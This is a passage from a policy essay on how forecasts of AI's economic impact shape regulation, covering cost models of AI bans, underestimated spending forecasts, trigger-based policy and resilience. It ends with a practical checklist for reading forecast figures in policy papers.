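Some critics argue that inflated estimates of AI's benefits bias decisions against safeguards. The best evidence from an official study is Frontier Economics' model. Frontier Economics assumed that a central regulator would ban 3.2% of AI firms and that existing regulators would ban 1.6%, then counted the banned firms' revenue as a loss. It put no monetary value on the harm the bans would prevent, because it found no way to quantify it. In such a model, doubling the market forecast doubles the estimated cost of the bans without raising their estimated benefit. Frontier Economics warned readers not to rely on the numbers alone, but ministers and journalists can quote a cost in pounds more easily than a page of discussion.

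There is less evidence that such figures changed decisions. The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024 despite the €31 billion estimate, and Britain's DSIT used a large forecast to argue for more safety testing. Sponsors seem to use large figures to support policies they already favour.

The opposite complaint is that low forecasts of spending left governments unprepared. Frontier Economics assumed slow growth in its staffing model and cited IDC's 2020 forecast for 2024, which was less than half of IDC's later figure. Most forecasters in Todd's comparison also underestimated AI. Shenk (2026) argues in *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* that if governments prepare for modest change and get rapid change instead, the results could include mass job losses and rules that no longer fit.

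This argument is right about the direction of the errors, but better spending forecasts probably would not have led to better preparation. The Commission did not derive its figure of 1 to 25 staff from any market forecast. Its 2021 proposal treated AI as many separate applications and had no specific rules for general-purpose models; lawmakers added those later. A higher forecast would have led officials to expect more applications of the kind they already had in mind. They needed to know that a new kind of product was coming, which they could not have learned from a spending total.

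The remaining view is that policy should not depend on point forecasts. Shenk notes that published estimates of AI's addition to yearly growth range from 0.1% to 30%, and that averaging them would not help because they are based on different ideas of how AI affects the economy. He proposes tracking data that agencies already collect, such as wages by occupation, the depth of AI adoption in each industry and the time researchers take to file patents. Governments would act when these data changed.

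Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly but argue that human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects. They call societal resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected defence against AI risks. Resilience measures such as backup systems and incident response are useful whichever forecast is right. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large international group of experts led by Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may adopt measures that do not work if they act early, but may be too late if they wait for strong evidence.

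That dilemma is also the main weakness of measured triggers. A trigger works only if the government can respond before the harm occurs, and Shenk acknowledges that some of the effects he wants to track take years to appear in the data. Officials can also move a trigger by changing what they count, as the Chinese statistics on the core AI industry show.

On balance, the case for triggers and resilience is the strongest of the three because it does not depend on predicting the size of the AI economy correctly. Regulators still need forecasts for decisions with long lead times, such as training testers or building public computing capacity. For these, they can plan for a range, as in the example above, and use triggers to decide when to expand.

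### Reading a forecast in a policy paper

- **Find the original sentence.** Look for "could", "up to" or "if", and check whether the policy paper kept the condition. The "if action is taken" in DSIT's foreword does not match the department's own explanation.
- **Check what the number counts.** A total that consists mostly of data centres is little use for estimating how many hiring tools a regulator will have to inspect.
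- **Check the units and the period.** Shenk calls the gap between two economists' estimates 25-fold, but one is 0.71% over ten years and the other is 18% a year, so the yearly gap is about ten times larger than that.
- **Work out the implied growth rate** from the latest measured figure, and compare it with growth so far.
- **Look up the same firm's older forecasts** for years that have now passed. If there are none, treat the number as untested.
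- **See which side of the comparison has a price.** If a paper puts a figure on the cost of a rule but not on the harm it prevents, the total cannot show whether the rule is worthwhile.
- **Halve the number, then triple it.** If the decision stays the same, the forecast does not matter to it. If the decision changes, plan for the range and set a date to review it.
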